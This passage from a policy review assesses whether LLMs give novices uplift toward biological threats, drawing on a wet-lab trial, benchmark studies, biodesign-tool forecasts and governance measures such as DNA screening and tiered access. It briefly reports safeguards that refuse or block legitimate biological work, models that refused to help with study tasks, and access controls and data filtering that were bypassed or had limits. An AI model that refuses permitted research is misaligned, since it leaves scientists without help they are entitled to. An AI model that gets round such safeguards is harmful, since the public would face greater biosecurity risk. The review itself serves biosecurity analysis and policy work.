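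The long virology task was the only benchmark that showed no gain, with novices scoring 58.2 percent without LLMs and 53.4 percent with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage LLMs would have provided by finding and explaining the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is uncertain. But it fits the view of NTI's skeptics that LLMs mostly make public knowledge easier to reach.

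Guardrails seem to have done little to slow people down. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of LLM users gave no sign of difficulty with them. This is weaker evidence than if the users had said they had no difficulty, but it still contrasts with RAND's study, in which whole teams went back to a search engine because of refusals.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested in a wet lab whether LLMs help novices with biology tasks. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

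Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instruction beyond safety and a short course on using LLMs. Participants had to work out a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and keep trying until they succeeded or ran out of time.

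The LLM group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The people assessing the samples did not know who had used an LLM. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which prevented them from choosing a more favorable one later. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

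The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 LLM users (5.2 percent) did so, as did five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

LLM users did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with LLMs and 55.3 percent without, just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.025). LLM users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. LLMs seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but not to have helped more people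 finish.

### What the 1.4-fold estimate allows

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the LLM group would have raised its completion rate from 5.2 percent to above the other group's 6.6 percent. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without LLMs and 40.4 percent with them, while a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both sets of estimates were too high, and the low success rates greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

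The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that an LLM multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with an LLM. The interval runs from about 15, which would mean that LLMs hinder beginners, to about 52. The estimated probability of at least some benefit is 85.5 percent.

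Based on the trial, a modest benefit is most likely for such tasks and a more than 2.6-fold improvement is unlikely, but no effect or a negative effect remains possible. Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It also covers the tasks separately. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA assembly. We therefore cannot infer from the trial how many beginners would manage the whole process by themselves.

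### Why beginners did better at the computer than at the bench

Zhang's novices improved their accuracy by a factor of about 3.5, which is above the upper end of Active Site's interval. The difference cannot be due to better models, because both studies mainly used LLMs from the first half of 2025.

This is partly because beginners struggle to notice when an LLM is wrong, as NTI's skeptics had pointed out. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language that a novice may not know. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. LLM users placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right items. An error that would lose one mark on a test can delay laboratory work by days.

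How people used the models may also matter. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the easiest way to describe a failing experiment. But people who used LLMs more heavily did not do significantly better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, LLM users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

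YouTube's popularity supports the NTI experts who thought that tacit knowledge limits what a chatbot can teach, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in text. The rest of the evidence fits their view less well, because the beginners' practical difficulties were not always where the theory of tacit knowledge predicted. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half the beginners managed it with the internet alone. Far more of them failed at DNA assembly, where the LLMs' errors were about facts, such as which sequence or material to use.

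This matters for predicting what newer models can do, because developers can fix factual errors more easily than a lack of manual skill. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, counting only questions it answered, compared with 21.6 percent for experts. Zhang's novices had scored 27.7 percent with 2025 LLMs. A 2026 model might help more of Active Site's participants succeed if wrong sequences held them back, but higher test scores will help less if the main obstacle was recognizing good advice and carrying it out. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview used a newer model but did not put beginners through eight weeks of laboratory work, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

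## Biodesign tools and governance: where Carter's report differs

In the NTI report, Carter and colleagues ask where someone could put up barriers between an AI model and a finished biological agent. Their answer covers biodesign tools, DNA providers, contract laboratories and public health systems, whereas uplift studies test only how much a chatbot helps its user.

Their recommendations therefore depend less on the size of the uplift. A DNA provider that checks its orders can stop a malicious customer whether that person learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctoral program. Uplift still matters for deciding how much cost and inconvenience the barriers are worth.

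### How the forecasts about biodesign tools have held up

NTI's experts had more confidence in biodesign tools' ability to design single proteins than whole pathogens, and they disagreed about how soon that would change. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a later US National Academies study for the Department of Defense, concluded that the tools could already design simple biomolecules such as toxins. It also concluded that they could not design a new virus capable of causing an epidemic, or modify an existing agent to cause one, because models were still poor at predicting how a virus spreads and causes disease. The National Academies shared the NTI experts' worry that AI-designed molecules could make DNA synthesis screening less reliable.

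In the same year, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models trained on DNA to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025). They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses, some quite unlike any known natural one.

This result supports the NTI experts who expected designs unlike anything in nature within five years. But the researchers had chosen a favorable case, a small, well-studied phage whose redesigned versions they could test quickly on bacteria. About 5 percent of the designs worked, whereas NTI's specialists reported 20 to 50 percent for their best protein tasks. The lower rate fits the specialists' warning that mistakes compound as designs grow. Nobody has a comparably quick and safe way to test how a new virus would spread among people. So although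 AI can now design a working viral genome, the National Academies' narrower conclusion about epidemics still holds.

Progress has been steady since then. Experts interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) described the months before April 2026 as a period of refinement. Biological models still did badly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of viral mutations, and a shortage of data limited them.

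The same experts reported that coding agents now let researchers run biological software with plain-language instructions. Sandbrink had warned about this combination of LLMs and biodesign tools in 2023. In one project, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Such laboratories can still do only certain kinds of work, but in another forecast, the experts said that within two to five years a model might repeatedly design molecules, test them and retrain itself on the results. That could remove the need for laboratory expertise, the change that the National Academies also said to watch for.

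### Guardrails, screening and preparedness

Carter and colleagues expected no single measure to work every time, so they proposed layers of defense, each making an attacker less likely to succeed.

They focused mostly on guardrails for the models, because these needed the most new work. They wanted developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests, have biosecurity experts red-team them before release, and give users a way to report hazardous answers. The experts doubted that tests before release would catch every kind of misuse, and a few suggested also monitoring models afterward. These guardrails work best if the developer keeps control of the model, which many LLM companies do but most academic developers of biodesign tools did not.

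At the digital-physical interface, the authors wanted governments to legally require DNA synthesis screening, which no country had done in 2023. They also wanted screening software that predicts what a sequence does, since existing software looked for similarity to known threats. They would extend customer checks to contract laboratories, university facilities that do work for others, and cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely. Some experts suggested that a central organization could verify each customer once and watch for suspicious patterns across providers, although scientists used to open access might resist.

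The uplift trials cannot show how much this layer would add, because even Active Site supplied its participants' materials.

The last layer is pandemic preparedness, including disease surveillance and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It would help against natural outbreaks even if AI did not raise the risk of an attack, and it is the only layer that still helps once an outbreak has begun. Carter and colleagues called for a dramatic increase in spending but did not say how much or how to divide money between preparedness and prevention.

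### Recommendations from MIT and RAND

Soice and colleagues, who ran the MIT classroom exercise, agreed with much of this. They wanted outside specialists to evaluate every new LLM larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. They also called for universal DNA screening and for contract laboratories to verify the material customers send them. Esvelt took part in both projects, so the agreement is not independent support.

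RAND's recommendations were narrower. Mouton and colleagues mainly wanted larger tests and continued monitoring as models improved, which gives a government little guidance on what to do in the meantime. Carter and colleagues recommended barriers that a government could start building before the evidence was complete.

The MIT and NTI authors differed most over training data. Soice and colleagues argued that an LLM cannot reveal or reason with information it does not have. They estimated that removing less than 1 percent of the publications in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. They called this estimate preliminary and did not explain how they reached it. They accepted that the models would become less useful for research in the affected fields, mostly virology.

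Many of NTI's experts were skeptical of restricting data. Much of the information is online in many copies, and the experts could not agree on what to restrict or who should decide. A list of the most dangerous publications could itself help an attacker. Pathogen sequences make up an outsized share of public DNA and protein databases, so removing them could damage general tools for protein design. Carter and colleagues left data limits as an open research question and suggested that privately held databases might be easier to control.

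The two groups were partly discussing different things. The MIT proposal concerned scientific papers used to train LLMs, while the objection about sequence databases applies mainly to biodesign tools.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained LLMs with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, some of them on text from which they had filtered material relevant to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. It also prevented the researchers from restoring that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. This was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards that developers add after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied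 it in the prompt, so the researchers recommended combining filtering with other defenses.

This is good evidence that the MIT proposal can work for an LLM that anyone can download, where built-in refusals offer little protection. It is weaker evidence for today's leading chatbots, which are much larger and can search the web. The researchers also tested the models' knowledge with questions, so they did not measure how much filtering would reduce a beginner's uplift.

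Carter's later work on biodesign tools puts less emphasis on withdrawing old data and more on taking care with new data. Carter and Butchello advise developers to consider a higher risk level for tools trained on new experimental data, particularly data about pathogens, which avoids the problem of removing data that is already public. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, pairs their framework with a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data, since limits on tools and limits on data address the same problem.

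### Objections to controlling biodesign tools

In 2023, Carter and colleagues asked who should have access to biodesign tools but did not settle on an answer. Their 2024 paper explored built-in guardrails, managed access and pilot projects to test them. Carter and Butchello's 2026 framework gives developers a scheme they could use, which sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes between downloading a full model and using it through an application programming interface (API), which lets people use a model online without getting a copy.

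| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Broad model of many organisms, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
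| 4: high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At level 2, a developer might check only an email address and an institutional affiliation. At level 4, it would also check project plans, for example by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from ones DNA providers already use.

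Many academics object to such limits because open sharing lets others check published results and improve the tools. Carter and Butchello reply that most tools would fall into the lower levels, and that peer review and attempts to reproduce a result should count as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. This answers the concern about checking results better than the one about shared development. At levels 3 and 4, the license would forbid users to pass the model on, which would hurt the loose groups of academics who often build these tools. However, a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and a seminar by the Asia Centre for Health Security, ACHS (2026), described open release as rapid and irreversible.

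Small developers may also lack the staff and equipment to run an API and check users for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap or free hosting and to pay for shared platforms that would manage access to many tools. That would help if funders agreed to pay. A few of NTI's experts also noted in 2023 that mandatory guardrails could serve the commercial interests of large LLM companies, which can afford to comply more easily than a university laboratory.

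Checks on legitimacy can also disadvantage researchers in poorer countries, whose institutions may be new or unfamiliar to the person checking. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not software, to review applications. They add that someone without powerful computers or programming skills may be unable to run a model they can freely download, but could use it through a well-designed API. This argument is strong if the API is free or cheap and the checks are fair, but the framework cannot guarantee either.

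Controlling computing power has the weakest support. A few NTI experts suggested licensing access to the large computing facilities that developers use for training, but many others were pessimistic. Developers can train many biodesign tools with modest resources, and people can adapt some LLMs on a laptop. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) similarly argues that rules written for LLMs may work less well for biodesign tools, which need less computing power and are often open source. Carter and colleagues listed computing power as a subject for research and did not try to rebut this argument. NTI's draft *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024) considered computing power separately for LLMs and biodesign tools. The separation makes sense because controls on computing could still reach the few companies that train the largest LLMs.

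### The AI-Bio Forum

Carter and colleagues proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum" where developers, biosecurity experts and governments would meet regularly to identify new risks, share guardrails and agree on norms. It would also need a strategy for handling information too hazardous to publish. A few interviewees wanted a formal body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others thought AI was changing too quickly and affected too many fields for central oversight. A forum would be easier to set up than an agency, but it would have no power to carry out inspections.

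NTI created the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024, and more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers attended its first meeting. Its members now include people from Google DeepMind, RAND and organizations in China, India, Nigeria and Jordan, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. The forum has working groups on biodesign tools and on risk assessment. In 2025, more than 35 experts issued a statement calling for action on AI and biological risk. NTI has since launched another group with the Chinese organization Concordia AI, with technical input from SecureBio, on how to evaluate biological capabilities.

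This recommendation has been carried out, but the Forum can only advise. The 2026 *Horizon Scan* reports that evaluators have produced many test results without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, a problem the Forum has yet to solve.

### Faster rules, and the slow case of DNA screening

In the NTI report, Carter and colleagues also called for a "radically new, more agile approach" to national governance because they thought ordinary rule-making was too slow for AI. They suggested that governments simplify their procedures, write policy with outside experts, or give recognized powers to independent bodies that can move faster. They expected some of these experiments to fail, so they recommended that governments try several, give them expiry dates and evaluate the results.

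DNA synthesis screening shows how far US policy-making is from this. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes more than two decades of mostly reactive steps by government and industry. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from providers that follow it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and will not take full effect until October 2027, four years after the NTI report.

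The new policy is stronger than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. NIST will red-team suppliers and software. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

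But the policy does not bind privately funded buyers, and a later administration could change it. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, also supported a legal requirement in an open letter in June 2026, according to one of the organizers in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support helps, but they also have an interest in barriers that other businesses would have to maintain.

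Outside experts gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Esvelt hoped it would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, the preparedness layer of the NTI report.

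The policy may still affect screening abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, and points to parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Full coverage is some way off. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of providers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

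### Restricted release of new models

Leading LLM developers have adopted access controls faster than governments have written rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, mainly because it is good at finding software security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved users only. In November, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public would get Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

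This resembles what Carter and colleagues recommended, though companies had their own reasons for doing it, and nothing shows that the NTI report caused it. Access controls can fail. The *Horizon Scan* notes reports that unauthorized people were using Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. It also records complaints that safeguards often block legitimate biological work, a problem Carter and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

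Biodesign tools have changed less. The University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a leading protein design tool, as open-source software in December 2025. Some companies keep their newest tools private, which limits misuse but makes it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes how Google DeepMind showed that it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. The 2023 report listed such watermarks as an option, and they could one day help DNA providers trace a design to its source. For now, the method is a proof of concept, and Carter and Butchello's access framework is voluntary.
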